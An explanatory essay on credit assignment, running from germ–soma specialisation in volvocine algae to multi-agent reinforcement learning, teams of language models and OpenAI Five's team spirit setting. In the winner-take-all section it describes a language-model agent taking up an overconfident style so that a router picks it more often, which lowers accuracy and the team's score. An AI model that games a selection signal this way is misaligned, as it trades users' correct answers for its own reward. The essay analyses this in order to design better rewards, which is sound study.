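Volvocine algae are freshwater green algae that range from single cells to colonies of tens of thousands. A cell must swim to survive, and it does so with flagella, small whips anchored by structures at their base. *Asymmetry, division of labour and the evolution of ageing in multicellular organisms* explains that the cell also needs these structures to divide, so it can't do both at once, though Michod, Viossat and colleagues (2006), in *Life-history evolution and the origin of multicellularity*, add that a cell can divide up to five times while its flagella still work, enough to make 32 cells.

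Colonies of 8 to 32 cells generally have no specialists. Colonies of 64 to 128 have some small cells that only swim, alongside larger ones that reproduce. *Volvox*, with 500 to 50,000 cells, has completely separate reproductive cells (germ) and swimming cells (soma). All the cells of a colony come from one founding cell, so the model assumes that genetic variation within the colony is negligible.

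Michod and colleagues give each cell a contribution to the colony's fecundity, *b*, and a contribution to its viability, *v*. A colony must survive and then reproduce, so its fitness is the product of the two totals:

$$W = \Big(\sum_i b_i\Big)\Big(\sum_i v_i\Big).$$

Each cell has limited resources, so contributing more to one component means contributing less to the other. Suppose a cell that only reproduces contributes *b* = 1 and *v* = 0, and a cell that only swims contributes *b* = 0 and *v* = 1. A colony with one of each has fitness 1 × 1 = 1. Whether two generalists can do better depends on the shape of the trade-off between those extremes.

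| Two-cell colony | Each cell's contributions | Total fecundity | Total viability | Fitness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialists | 1 and 0; 0 and 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Generalists, concave trade-off | 0.5 and 0.7 | 1.0 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Generalists, linear trade-off | 0.5 and 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1 |
| Generalists, convex trade-off | 0.5 and 0.3 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

Under a convex trade-off, a cell that splits its effort has *b* + *v* below 1. This keeps *bv* below 1/4 and the fitness of two identical cells below 1, so specialists always do better. Under a linear trade-off, specialists can match generalists but never beat them, as Michod and colleagues prove for groups of any size.

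Specialising benefits cells only as a group. A specialised cell would have no fitness on its own, because either its fecundity (*b*) or its viability (*v*) is zero, but a pair with one cell of each type has a fitness of 1. Michod and colleagues show that the fitness of a group of *n* cells, divided by *n*², is the average of *bv* minus the covariance of *b* and *v*. Two generalists under a convex trade-off have an average *bv* of 0.15 and no covariance, which gives 4 × 0.15 = 0.6. The two specialists have an average *bv* of 0 and a covariance of −0.25, which gives 4 × 0.25 = 1.

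Michod and colleagues think that larger groups make the trade-off convex because a cell must put in some initial effort before it can reproduce. A volvocine embryo contains all the cells of the adult, so a cell must grow a great deal before it can produce a new colony. Suppose a cell must put 40 per cent of its total effort into reproduction before it yields any offspring, and fecundity then rises in proportion to further effort. A cell that puts in 70 per cent has half the maximum fecundity and 30 per cent of its effort left for viability. The convex generalists in the table divide their effort this way, which is the best two identical cells can do. If no initial effort were needed, identical cells would tie with specialists at a fitness of 1. Each extra 10 percentage points of initial effort lowers the identical cells' best fitness by 0.1.

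*The evolution of convex trade-offs enables the transition towards multicellularity* supports part of this account with an experiment on ten genetically uniform lines of a single-celled volvocine alga, which the researchers kept for a long time with a small predator, a rotifer. Algae that had evolved with the predator were more likely to grow in groups, and the tendency was heritable. The trade-off between survival and reproduction in these groups was convex, which is the condition that should favour germ and soma, but the experiment did not show germ and soma evolving.

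### One curve, two kinds of sacrifice

Michod's colony can be treated as a team in the theory of Amir and colleagues, with cells as the members and reproduction and survival as the two tasks. In both theories, whether identical members should specialise depends on curvature. Because of the initial cost of reproduction, a given total of reproductive effort yields more offspring when one cell supplies it all. Viability depends only on the total effort, so concentrating that effort in one cell raises the fecundity score without lowering the viability score, and the colony gains from having specialists. Multiplying the two scores favours a balance between them, as a concave outer aggregator does.

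Cells and copies of a network also take up their roles in similar ways. In *Volvox carteri*, the mother cell divides unequally early in development, and this determines which cells become germ and which become soma. The cells have the same genes but respond to different starting conditions. Similarly, giving each copy of a network a different label is enough for copies with the same weights to take on different roles.

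The comparison with germ and soma fails on what a part gives up when it specialises. A somatic cell of *Volvox* leaves no descendants, so Michod (2007), in *Evolution of Individuality During the Transition from Unicellular to Multicellular Life*, describes the start of this specialisation as the origin of reproductive altruism. Selection can favour this sacrifice because the germ cells carry the same genes.

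A hider that spends the game holding a box in place receives the same reward as its teammates and has no line of descendants to lose, so the cost *c* in Hamilton's rule is zero. If agents were rewarded individually, the one in the minor role would receive less, and training would make the whole team less likely to take on that role.

Specialisation also changes the cells of a colony more deeply than it changes agents with shared weights. Michod and colleagues argue that cells give up their autonomy as they specialise, so that fitness passes from the cell to the group. On this view, the division into germ and soma is evidence that the group has become a new individual. An agent with shared weights loses no abilities when it takes on a role, because its network can still perform every other role. An engineer could give it a different job in the next game by changing its label, or remove it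 and give its job to another copy.

Members with separate weights are closer to somatic cells in that they may be unable to take over each other's roles. A robot whose own network has learned only to guard cannot replace a lost scorer without further training, so the team depends on each member more than it would if they all shared weights. This mutual dependence resembles one of West and colleagues' conditions for a transition, although it concerns performance and not reproduction.

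## Why is it hard for a member to learn from a reward earned by the whole team?

On average, a common team reward updates each member's policy in the right direction, which is why it produced cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma between copies. In any single attempt, though, the update also depends on what the other members happened to do. If one of ten robots does something useful while the other nine perform badly, the team's return may fall below the baseline, and training then makes the useful action less likely.

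### Ten members, ten times the samples

Suppose the team's return *G* is the sum of the members' scores *X*₁ to *X*ₙ. Let *s*ᵢ be the gradient of log π for member *i*'s action, as in the policy-gradient formula. If that action does not affect the other members' scores, then

$$\mathbb{E}[G s_i] = \mathbb{E}[X_i s_i] + \sum_{j \neq i} \mathbb{E}[X_j]\,\mathbb{E}[s_i] = \mathbb{E}[X_i s_i],$$

because the average of *s*ᵢ is zero. The other members' scores therefore leave the average gradient unchanged, but they make each estimate of it noisier. If every score has an independent random part with variance σ², the random part of *G* has variance *n*σ².

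Suppose a robot is choosing between two routes, one of which earns an extra point on average, and luck moves each robot's score by about 2 points (σ = 2). A robot working alone would need to try each route 72 times before the difference between the averages was three times its standard error. With a common reward, that number grows in proportion to the size of the team, so each robot would need 144 tries per route in a team of two and 720 in a team of ten.

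Bagnell and Ng, in *On Local Rewards and Scaling Distributed Reinforcement Learning*, proved that, in general, any learning rule that sees only the team's reward needs more data as the team grows. In a simple version of their problem, each of *n* traffic lights has two settings, one of them right, and the learner sees only how many lights were right each day. That number can take *n* + 1 values, so after *m* days there are at most (*n* + 1)ᵐ possible records, and the learner can reach at most that many policies. If the right settings are random, any one policy has an exponentially small chance of being nearly right. The learner therefore needs at least (0.32*n* − 1.4)/ln(*n* + 1) days to be sure of getting within 5 per cent of the best result. For 100,000 lights, that is about 2,800 days, whereas one day would be enough if the learner could see whether each light was right.

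Bagnell and Ng also showed that with local rewards, the number of trials needs to grow only with the logarithm of *n*, provided that each agent directly affects only a few neighbours and the agents explore well. In a simulated computer network where failures spread between neighbouring machines, REINFORCE learned much faster from local rewards than from the total reward. They warn that learning from local rewards is not guaranteed to find the best cooperative policy.

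Parameter sharing can make up for the noise when all members face the same choice. If the ten robots run one network, each attempt contains ten tries at choosing a route. The network needs ten times as many tries as a lone robot would, but it learns in the same number of attempts as the lone robot. Rewarding each robot for its own score would make learning ten times faster still. The traffic lights gain nothing from sharing because the right setting is different for each light.

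### The lazy agent

A member can also stop contributing because a teammate learned a useful policy first. The member's own attempts to learn then get in the teammate's way and lower the team reward, so training discourages those attempts. Sunehag, Lever and colleagues (2017) call this the lazy agent problem in *Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning*.

One example is a football team of two whose reward is the number of goals. Suppose the better player scores from 30 per cent of its shots and the weaker one from 5 per cent. Each time the weaker player shoots instead of passing to the better one, the team scores a quarter of a goal less on average. Training therefore makes the weaker player shoot less, and it never gets the practice that would improve its aim. Even an exact gradient would have this effect, since passing is the better choice at the players' current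 level of skill.

Sunehag and colleagues tested nine designs on small two-player maze games, with ten training runs each. In one game, players collected items at one end of a map and carried them to the other, earning the team 3 points for each pick-up and 5 for each delivery. They did best by taking turns, with one returning as the other set out. On a map with a single narrow corridor, where players could block each other, one player became a lazy agent when the two had separate weights. With shared weights and a label for each player, the team learned the task perfectly, since each player gained whatever skill the other learned.

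Sharing weights worked badly in another game, where one player's rewards were ten times larger than the other's. Across the games, designs that learned to split the team's estimated value among the members did much better than one central controller or two independent learners. The independent learners were prone to what Sunehag and colleagues call spurious rewards. A player could receive points for a delivery it never saw and associate them with whatever it was doing at the time.

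### Difference rewards

One way to remove the noise is to subtract what the team would have earned if the member had done something else. The difference reward for member *i* is

$$D_i = G(a_i, a_{-i}) - G(c_i, a_{-i}),$$

where *a*₋ᵢ stands for the other members' actions and *c*ᵢ is a fixed default action, such as standing still. The second term does not depend on what member *i* does. Any change of action therefore alters *D*ᵢ and *G* by the same amount, and a member that raises its difference reward also raises the team's return.

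The subtraction also removes the parts of *G* that the member has no influence over. If *G* is the sum of the robots' scores and luck is the same in both terms, the scores of the other nine cancel. The robot choosing a route is then back to needing about 72 tries of each route, instead of 720.

David Wolpert and Kagan Tumer developed this idea around 2000 as part of a theory of collectives. *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence* calls one version the "wonderful life" reward, which compares the world as it is with one where the agent's choice is held at a fixed value. *Optimal Payoff Functions for Members of Collectives* describes an "aristocrat" version, which compares the agent's action with its average action. In Wolpert and Tumer's experiments, both did better than giving every agent the team's reward.

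*Collectives for the Optimal Combination of Imperfect Objects* distinguishes two properties of an agent's reward. The reward is factored if the agent can raise it only by raising the team's reward, and it is learnable to the extent that it depends on the agent's own move rather than the moves of others. Every difference reward is factored, but a factored reward usually can't be perfectly learnable for every agent, because the value of one agent's move depends on what the others do.

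To calculate a difference reward, engineers need to know what would have happened if the member had taken the default action. In a simulator, they can restore the situation and run it again, once for each member, but they can't do this in a game or physical system that doesn't allow resets. They also have to choose the default action, and standing still, for example, might be harmless for a robot in an open arena but disastrous for one in a doorway.

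### The counterfactual baseline

Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients*, avoided both requirements with a method they called COMA. During training, a single network called a critic learns to estimate *Q*(*s*, *a*), the expected return when the team takes joint action *a* in state *s*. For each member, COMA then subtracts the average estimate over that member's own possible actions, with everyone else's actions unchanged:

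$$A_i(s, a) = Q(s, a) - \sum_{a_i'} \pi(a_i' \mid h_i)\, Q\big(s, (a_i', a_{-i})\big).$$

Here *h*ᵢ is what the member has observed and done so far. The second term is the baseline, and the result replaces the return in the policy gradient.

Suppose a robot is equally likely to help its partner with a large token, worth 10 points to the team, or to push a small one, worth 1 point. The rest of the team is earning 7 points. If the partner is already at the large token, *Q* is 17 for helping and 8 for pushing the small token. The baseline is the average of the two, 12.5, so the robot's credit is +4.5 for helping and −4.5 for pushing the small token. If the partner is elsewhere, *Q* is 7 for going to the large token and 8 for pushing the small one, so the baseline is 7.5 and the credits are −0.5 and +0.5. The other robots' 7 points cancel in both cases because they are included in both *Q* and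 the baseline.

Subtracting the baseline does not change the expected gradient. The baseline, *b*, depends on the state and the other members' actions but not on the action member *i* actually took. With those fixed, its average contribution to the gradient is

$$\sum_{a_i} \pi(a_i \mid h_i)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi(a_i \mid h_i)\, b = b\, \nabla_\theta \sum_{a_i} \pi(a_i \mid h_i) = b\, \nabla_\theta 1 = 0.$$

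The first step uses the fact that π times the gradient of log π is the gradient of π. The probabilities always add up to 1, so the gradient of their sum is zero.

Foerster and colleagues tested COMA in StarCraft battles where each unit could see only as far as it could shoot. All the units used the same weights and received the same reward, which was based mainly on damage, kills and victory. The table gives win rates at the end of training, in per cent, averaged over 35 runs.

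| Battle | Critics that see only one member's view | Central critic, ordinary baseline | COMA | Hand-written rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 marines a side | 56 | 83 | 87 | 35 |
| 5 marines a side | 63 | 71 | 81 | 66 |
| 5 wraiths a side | 57 | 76 | 82 | 70 |
| 2 dragoons and 3 zealots a side | 27 | 39 | 47 | 63 |

The first two columns show the better of two variants. The counterfactual baseline added between 4 and 10 points. Moving from local critics to a central one added between 8 and 27 points, and more than the baseline did in three of the four battles. In the only battle with mixed units, COMA did worse than the hand-written rule, under which every unit advanced and fired at one enemy at a time.

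### Shapley values

A difference reward can mislead when several members could each have done the same job. If exactly two robots push a large token, removing either one would lose the team all ten points, so each robot has a difference reward of 10. If a third robot joins in, the token would still move without any one of them, so all three have a difference reward of zero.

The game theorist Lloyd Shapley proposed a division in the 1950s that always adds up to the total. It imagines the members joining the team one at a time, records how much the team's result rises as each one joins, and averages over every possible order. If *v*(*S*) is what a subset *S* of the members would earn, the Shapley value of member *i* is

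$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \not\ni i} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big].$$

Two robots pushing the token get 5 points each. With three robots, only the second to join makes a difference. Each robot is second in a third of the possible joining orders, so each gets 3⅓ points.

Shapley values divide credit fairly for a finished job, but they can be a poor guide to what to do next. The third robot could leave without any loss to the team, so its difference reward is zero, but a Shapley share would reward it for staying. Computing exact Shapley values also requires the result for every subset of members, which means 1,024 subsets for ten robots.

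### When the plain team reward was enough

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) is a policy-gradient method that limits how far each update can move the policy. A common way to apply it to a team is to train one shared network and weight every member's action by the same estimate of how well the joint action did, so the update does not separate one member's contribution from another's.

In 2020, Christian Schroeder de Witt and colleagues found that PPO with shared weights matched or beat the leading methods on a standard set of StarCraft battles, even when each member's critic received only that member's observations. In 2021, Chao Yu and colleagues reported similarly strong results for PPO with a central critic in StarCraft and three other cooperative settings, including the card game Hanabi. Neither method used a counterfactual baseline.

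There are several likely reasons. Units of the same type often face the same choice, so a shared network can pool their experience. A critic that sees only one member's view also partly separates that member's effect on the reward from its teammates' effects, as COMA is designed to do. *Contrasting Centralized and Decentralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2021) proves that once critics have learned the true values, the gradient is at least as noisy with a central critic as with local ones. This is because a local critic's estimate averages over what the others might do, while a central critic's estimate changes with their actions.

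That result applies only after the critics have finished learning, so it does not conflict with the gains from central critics in 2017. Foerster and colleagues attribute those gains to the central critic's more accurate estimates.

Noise still mattered in the PPO methods. Kuba, Wen and colleagues (2021) proved in *Settling the Variance of Multi-Agent Policy Gradients* that the extra variance from a joint critic grows at most linearly with the number of agents and quadratically with how much their individual actions affect the return. COMA's baseline removes noise from the other agents but not from an agent's own exploration. Kuba and colleagues derived the baseline that minimises the total noise, and adding it improved both COMA and multi-agent PPO in StarCraft and simulated robot control.

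The StarCraft battles were also easier than they looked. In 2022, Benjamin Ellis and colleagues showed that a policy given only the time step could win a fair share of games in many of them, because each battle began in much the same way. They released a version with random starting positions and unit types, on which the leading methods did considerably worse. The early PPO results therefore show that a plain team reward is enough for some tasks with similar members and predictable events, but they provide little evidence about larger or more varied teams.

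### Re-running a conversation

Credit assignment is again a practical problem for teams of language models, which often get a single score for a final answer after several agents have written long messages. There is still little work on crediting individual members. In *From Reasoning to Agentic*, Zhang (2026) counted 56 credit assignment methods for language models up to July 2026, four of them for multi-agent systems. Zhang's earlier survey, *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces*, found only one method among 84 entries that explicitly estimated the counterfactual value of a single message.

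That method is C3, which Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) describe in *The Trace Is the State*. Agents that communicate only through text have an advantage over robots and StarCraft units because engineers can restore their conversation at any point. C3 returns to the point before an agent wrote a message, samples several alternative messages, and lets the rest of the team finish the task after each one. A message's credit is its average score minus the average for the alternatives. This is a difference reward in which the agent's other likely messages replace the default action.

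In the main experiment, one agent (the Reasoner) wrote a plan for a mathematics problem and another (the Actor) wrote the solution. Both started from Qwen3-4B, an open-weight language model. Chen and colleagues first checked how well different methods ranked alternative messages, using the average of 16 fresh re-runs per message as a reference. C3's ranking from four re-runs had a correlation of 0.69 with the reference, close to the correlation of 0.73 between two such references. A critic trained on the same data had a correlation of 0.29 with the reference.

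They then trained the team with three methods, each using eight runs per problem. C3 sampled two plans and four solutions for each plan, while the other two methods used eight independent runs. One of these two scored the run as a whole and gave every message that score, and the other used a central critic. The table shows accuracy in per cent, averaged over five training seeds.

| Test | Central critic | Shared score | C3 |
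|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 69.3 | 74.5 | 82.8 |
| AIME 2025 | 3.3 | 5.3 | 8.0 |
| CMATH | 95.3 | 96.1 | 96.3 |
| GSM8K | 92.9 | 93.4 | 93.4 |

C3 gained 8.3 points over the shared score on MATH500 but tied with it on GSM8K, where the team already got more than nine in ten problems right. Answers in both tests were limited to 512 tokens, or word fragments. With a limit of 2,048 tokens and one trained model per method, the gains over the starting model were smaller, averaging 2.26 points for C3 and 1.17 for the central critic across four tests. C3 used 37 per cent fewer training tokens than the central critic because it regenerated only the messages after the one it was testing.

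Re-runs gave less reliable credit in longer teams. Chen and colleagues split the re-runs in half and checked whether both halves ranked the opening messages the same way. The correlation was 0.64 for two agents, 0.15 for a chain of five and 0.01 for a chain of ten. From two agents to ten, the noise variance only doubled, but the variance in the messages' true values fell from 0.077 to 0.003. The first of ten agents could hardly change the answer by choosing a different message, so there was almost no effect to credit it for.

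Li, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-agent Collaboration*, used a method that needs less computation for a similar pair of agents, a Thinker and a Solver. They credited the Thinker with the difference between the pair's score and the Solver's score alone. On MATH500, this counterfactual credit beat a shared reward by 1.0 to 2.2 points for four base models under one training algorithm. With a different algorithm and Olmo3-7B, the shared reward scored higher, at 87.0 to 84.4. On the small AMC23 test, one model scored 57.5 per cent with the shared reward and 45.0 with counterfactual credit, while another scored 20.0 and 35.0 respectively. The counterfactual method used extra scoring runs. Li and colleagues conclude only that individual credit is often useful.

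Removing an agent measures something different from replacing its message. Chen and colleagues point out that a Solver would never be without a plan in normal use, so removing the Thinker measures the value of its presence. This comparison does not change the ranking of the Thinker's possible plans, but it can distort comparisons between agents.

It may be impossible to tell from logs alone, however many there are, whether a member's action helped the team. Zhang gives a proof that can be illustrated with a team that always succeeds and whose planner always writes long plans for hard problems and short ones for easy problems. The logs do not record which problems were hard. Long plans might help on average, because hard problems need them and easy ones succeed with either length. Or they might hurt, because they would ruin the easy problems and hard ones succeed with either length. The logs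 would be identical in both cases. To tell which is true, someone has to restore the same situation and try the other plan.

### Lazy members and free-riders

Li and colleagues argue that shared rewards can encourage free-riding, and an idle Thinker looks like a free-rider. In economics and biology, however, a free-rider gains by holding back, because it shares the benefit without giving up anything to help. The robots that ignored large tokens in Waibel and colleagues' mixed teams were free-riders in this sense. With better information about each robot's own points, selection would have favoured ignoring the tokens even more reliably.

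A member trained on a common team reward with no private costs gains nothing by being idle. Noise in the return does not change this, because the noise is the same for every member. If such a member contributes less than it could, the likely cause is that training has too little information about what its actions achieve.

Engineers can test whether noise is keeping a member idle by adding a counterfactual baseline. The baseline reduces noise in each member's gradient but leaves the expected gradient unchanged, so it doesn't change what training favours on average. If the member then starts to contribute, its idleness came from noise. Policing in a honeybee colony works differently, because it changes what selection favours.

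The test would miss the weaker footballer, whose expected gradient already discourages it from shooting. Its current shots don't show how well it would shoot after practice. Engineers could train it alone for a while and then return it to the team. If two good shooters score more goals than one, both players receive the higher reward, so neither benefits from the weaker one's passivity.

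## When does dividing the reward set members against the team?

A member can gain by holding back if contributing carries a penalty that it alone bears, or if it receives only part of what the team earns.

### Shared output and private effort

Holmstrom's *Moral Hazard in Teams* (1982) studies the free-rider problem among people who work together. Border's *Moral hazard in teams* sets out the model as a game. Members choose how much effort to make, but only the team's total output is observable, so pay can depend only on that. A sharing rule sets each member's payment for every level of output. The rule balances the budget if the payments always add up to the output. Some payments may be negative, which amounts to a fine.

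Suppose the members' efforts *e*₁ to *e*ₙ produce output *y*, and effort costs member *i* an amount *c*ᵢ(*e*ᵢ). The team does best when each member works until a little more effort would add only as much output as it costs:

$$\frac{\partial y}{\partial e_i} = c_i'(e_i).$$

A member that maximises its own payment *s*ᵢ(*y*) minus its own cost stops when

$$s_i'(y)\,\frac{\partial y}{\partial e_i} = c_i'(e_i).$$

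The conditions agree only if *s*ᵢ′ is 1, meaning that the member receives all of any additional output. But if the payments add up to the output, their slopes add up to 1, so they can't all be 1 in a team of two or more. No budget-balanced sharing rule therefore gives efficient effort.

For example, suppose output is the sum of the partners' efforts and an effort of *e* costs *e*²/2. Two partners maximize their surplus (output minus cost) when each makes an effort of 1, which produces 2 at a total cost of 1. If they split the output equally, each makes an effort of only 0.5, and the surplus falls from 1 to 0.75. Ten partners could produce a surplus of 5, but with equal shares each makes an effort of 0.1 and the surplus is only 0.95.

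Holmstrom concluded that a team can benefit from a principal who runs a scheme that does not balance the budget. In one such scheme, described in notes entitled *Holmstrom (1999)*, members share the output equally if they reach the efficient level, and otherwise each member's payment falls by the entire shortfall. If one of two partners cuts its effort by 0.1, both payments fall from 1 to 0.9, and 0.1 of the output goes to neither. That partner bears the full loss, so it gains nothing by slacking. However, the partners would then want to renegotiate and share the withheld output.

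Rasmusen (1987), in *Moral hazard in risk-averse teams*, found that such contracts do not generally work if members dislike risk, but that risk aversion makes a budget-balanced solution possible in some cases. A "massacre" contract, which punishes all members but one when output is low, can produce efficient effort under a wider range of conditions than any other budget-balanced contract.

An engineer training a team does not have to balance a budget, because reward is a number in a program. Ten robots can each receive the team's whole score, so each robot's reward rises by one point for every point the team gains (a slope of 1). The economists' problem arises only if the engineer chooses to divide the score.

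### Paying only the selected agent

Ben-Gal and Tong (2026) analysed a division of this kind in *Marginal-Contribution Policy Gradients under Filtered Feedback for Multi-Agent LLMs*. Several language-model agents each write an answer to the same question, a router picks one answer to deploy, and only that answer gets a score, *G*. Under shared reward, every agent trains on *G*. Under winner-take-all, the selected agent trains on *G* and the others get nothing, so the agents' rewards add up to the score.

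Let *U*ᵢ be agent *i*'s average payment under winner-take-all, and let *J* be the average score of the whole system. One agent is always selected, so *J* is the sum of all the *U*s. Writing *θ*ᵢ for agent *i*'s weights, the gradient that would improve the system is

$$\nabla_{\theta_i} J = \nabla_{\theta_i} U_i + \nabla_{\theta_i} \sum_{j \neq i} U_j.$$

Winner-take-all follows only the first term, so it maximises the agent's private return. Its bias is minus the second term, the effect of agent *i*'s behaviour on what its competitors earn. When an agent makes itself more likely to be selected, it makes the others less likely to be selected, and its training leaves out the score they would have earned.

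Ben-Gal and Tong illustrate the individual rewards with an example of two agents. The router selects agent 1 with probability 0.8, and a correct answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0. Agent 1's contribution is the system's average score with both agents minus its score if agent 2's answer were always deployed.

| Correct answers | Average score | Agent 1's pay under winner-take-all | Agent 1's contribution | Score taken from agent 2 |
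|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Agent 1 only | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Agent 2 only | 0.2 | 0 | −0.8 | 0.8 |

In every row, agent 1's reward equals its contribution plus what it takes from agent 2. When both agents are right, agent 1 gets 0.8 for being selected, although the system would have scored just as well without it.

Excess reward misleads training only when the router responds to something the agent controls. If the router ignores the answers, agent 1 can't change how often it displaces agent 2, and the bias is zero. But suppose the router initially picks each agent half the time, agent 1 is right 60 per cent of the time and agent 2 is right 90 per cent of the time. Agent 1 could adopt a more confident style that raises its chance of selection to 80 per cent but lowers its accuracy to 50 per cent. Its average reward would rise from 0.30 to 0.40, while agent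 2's would fall from 0.45 to 0.18. Winner-take-all therefore reinforces the confident style, even though it lowers the system's average score from 0.75 to 0.58.

### Why one credit number per agent is not enough

An engineer can avoid the problem by giving each agent a fixed number for its contribution only if the agents do not interact. Ben-Gal and Tong proved that otherwise no set of numbers adds up correctly for every possible group of agents. Each agent also forms a group of one, so its number must equal what it would earn alone. A pair's value must then be the sum of the two solo values, and likewise for larger groups.

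Two robots pushing a large token break this rule, since they earn ten points together and nothing alone. Their Shapley values of five points each are correct for the pair but not for either robot alone. A robot's contribution depends on which others are already there, so it adds nothing to an empty arena and ten points when a partner is waiting at the token. If contributions must add up to the group's value in whatever order the members join, each one must equal the group's value after that member joins minus its value before.

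This result limits what a credit number can describe, but the number can still be useful for training. A difference reward, such as the team's score minus the score without the agent, pushes training in the right direction on average, even though it doesn't measure the agent's contribution to every possible group.

### Training with three agents and with nine

Ben-Gal and Tong tested their theory on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Their agents were copies of Llama-3.2-3B, a small open-weight language model, each with its own prompt and small set of trainable weights.

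One experiment used three agents and a router that learned which answers to pick. It compared shared reward with two unbiased alternatives. The first estimated an agent's contribution from the score of the deployed answer, which required dividing by the router's selection probabilities. These become very small once the router is confident. Late in training, the estimate was 15 times as noisy as shared reward, measured by the mean squared size of the updates. The second, a hybrid signal, left out that division and was about a quarter less noisy than shared reward overall.

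The less noisy signal did not lead to better training. Over seven runs of 500 updates, accuracy rose by 4.6 percentage points with shared reward, 3.3 with the hybrid and 3.4 with the estimated contribution, and these differences were within the variation between runs. Ben-Gal and Tong had recorded four predictions about these runs in advance, and all four failed.

They then built teams of nine, because the noise an agent receives from its teammates grows with team size. Three agents stayed untrained, and the other six formed two sets of three identical copies. In each set, one copy trained on shared reward, one on winner-take-all and one on an estimate of its contribution. The copies saw the same problems and scores, so luck in the team's results could not favour one signal over another. The table shows the average change in accuracy in percentage points and, in brackets, the number of copies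 that ended more than 5 points below the untrained model.

| Learning rate | Teams | Shared reward | Winner-take-all | Estimated contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000005 | 5 | +0.3 (0 of 10) | +2.1 (0 of 10) | +4.6 (0 of 10) |
| 0.00001 | 5 | +2.8 (0 of 10) | +6.5 (0 of 10) | +4.9 (0 of 10) |
| 0.00002 | 5 | −11.7 (4 of 10) | +2.4 (1 of 10) | +8.3 (0 of 10) |
| 0.00004 | 3 | −45.2 (6 of 6) | −10.9 (3 of 6) | −7.5 (3 of 6) |
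| 0.00008 | 3 | −58.4 (6 of 6) | −56.0 (6 of 6) | −49.7 (5 of 6) |

The planned test covered the three lowest rates. At these rates, the copy trained on its estimated contribution beat the copy trained on shared reward in 24 of 30 comparisons (p = 0.000075). It beat the winner-take-all copy in 21 of 30, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.071).

Winner-take-all's good result is not evidence that it is safe, because the router in these teams picked answers uniformly at random. No agent could make itself more likely to be selected, so winner-take-all had no bias. The experiment compared only how noisy the signals were, and winner-take-all was about a third as noisy as shared reward.

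The language-model experiments do not show that the bias does harm either. With the learned router, Ben-Gal and Tong could not statistically distinguish the average update under winner-take-all from the one under shared reward. Two shorter training runs with winner-take-all were also inconclusive. The direct evidence of harm comes from eight small simulated systems in which a router scored the agents' actions. Winner-take-all finished below shared reward in all eight, achieving on average 85 per cent of the possible improvement, compared with 99 per cent for shared reward. The proof applies to any router that depends on the answers, but it is not known how much a real team of language models would lose.

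### Team spirit in OpenAI Five

Engineers can also mix each agent's own reward with a team reward. The best-known case is OpenAI Five, which Berner, Brockman and colleagues trained to play Dota 2, a video game in which two teams of five heroes try to destroy each other's base (*Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2019). Five copies of one network controlled the heroes, each with an input that identified its hero. In April 2019 the system beat the reigning world champions two games to none.

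Many of the scores that the heroes trained on, such as those for gaining gold or dying, belonged to a single hero. A setting called team spirit, written *t* here, determined how far the five shared them. If hero *i*'s own score is *x*ᵢ and the team's average is *x̄*, its reward is

$$R_i = t\,\bar{x} + (1-t)\,x_i.$$

With *n* heroes, each hero's score makes up 1/*n* of the average, so

$$R_i = \Big(1 - t + \frac{t}{n}\Big)x_i + \frac{t}{n}\sum_{j \neq i} x_j.$$

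The implied relatedness is the weight on a teammate's score divided by the weight on one's own:

$$r = \frac{t}{n - (n-1)t}.$$

With five heroes and a team spirit of *t* = 0.5, a hero's own score has weight 0.6 and each teammate's has weight 0.1, so the implied relatedness is 1/6. A hero would give up one point only if its teammates gained more than six in total. For heroes to treat teammates like full siblings, whose relatedness is 1/2, *t* would have to be about 0.83.

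| Team spirit | Weight on own score | Weight on each teammate's score | Implied relatedness | Tries needed, relative to own reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.3 | 0.76 | 0.06 | 0.08 | 1.02 |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.17 | 1.11 |
| 0.8 | 0.36 | 0.16 | 0.44 | 1.79 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1 | 5 |

The last column shows how many times as many attempts a hero needs with reward sharing as without it to learn the value of an action that affects only its own score. This number is 1 + 4*r*² if the other heroes' scores vary independently and by the same amount. Raising the degree of sharing from 0 to 0.5 adds little noise, and most of the increase comes between 0.8 and 1.

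At *t* = 1, each hero receives a fifth of the team's total reward. The same share would make Holmstrom's partners slack, because each would keep only part of the output while bearing all of their own effort. It does no harm here because the heroes share losses as well as gains, so a hero that dies for the team bears only a fifth of the penalty.

Team spirit leaves the team's average score unchanged and multiplies every difference between teammates' scores by 1 − *t*. In the Price equation for the policy gradient, the between-team term therefore stays the same and the within-team term is multiplied by 1 − *t*. At *t* = 1 the within-team term disappears, as it does under any common team reward. In the prisoner's dilemma between copies, where the between-team term was +0.25 and the within-team term was −0.625, training would favour cooperation once team spirit exceeded 0.6.

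Berner and colleagues started team spirit at 0.3 and raised it to 1 during training. A low value makes it easier for heroes to learn which of their own actions lead to reward, but it also encourages them to compete, and early bots took kills from one another. In separate short experiments, runs with a value of 0 improved fastest at the very start, but runs with 0.3 and 0.5 soon overtook them. Berner and colleagues expected 1 to work best late in training because it gives the reward they cared about, but they did not test this.

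They later trained a second agent, Rerun, from scratch. After 13 days they began raising its team spirit from 0.3 to 0.8. They planned to raise it to 1 later, but the agent reached the original's skill level first, so full team spirit was not necessary for reaching that level. Even at 0.8, the implied relatedness is only 0.44, so a hero could still gain from some actions that were a net loss for the team. The 0.44 covers only the scores given to individual heroes. All five heroes received the same score for the state of their team's buildings at every setting, so their interests were closer than the table suggests.

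An expensive weapon, the Divine Rapier, also caused trouble in Rerun. The agents' skill fell as they began to use it, and kept improving when Berner and colleagues banned it. The researchers suspect that the weapon caused no such trouble in the original run because they added it after team spirit had reached 1. That would fit a conflict between heroes, but they did not run Rerun with both the weapon and full team spirit, so the cause could be something else.

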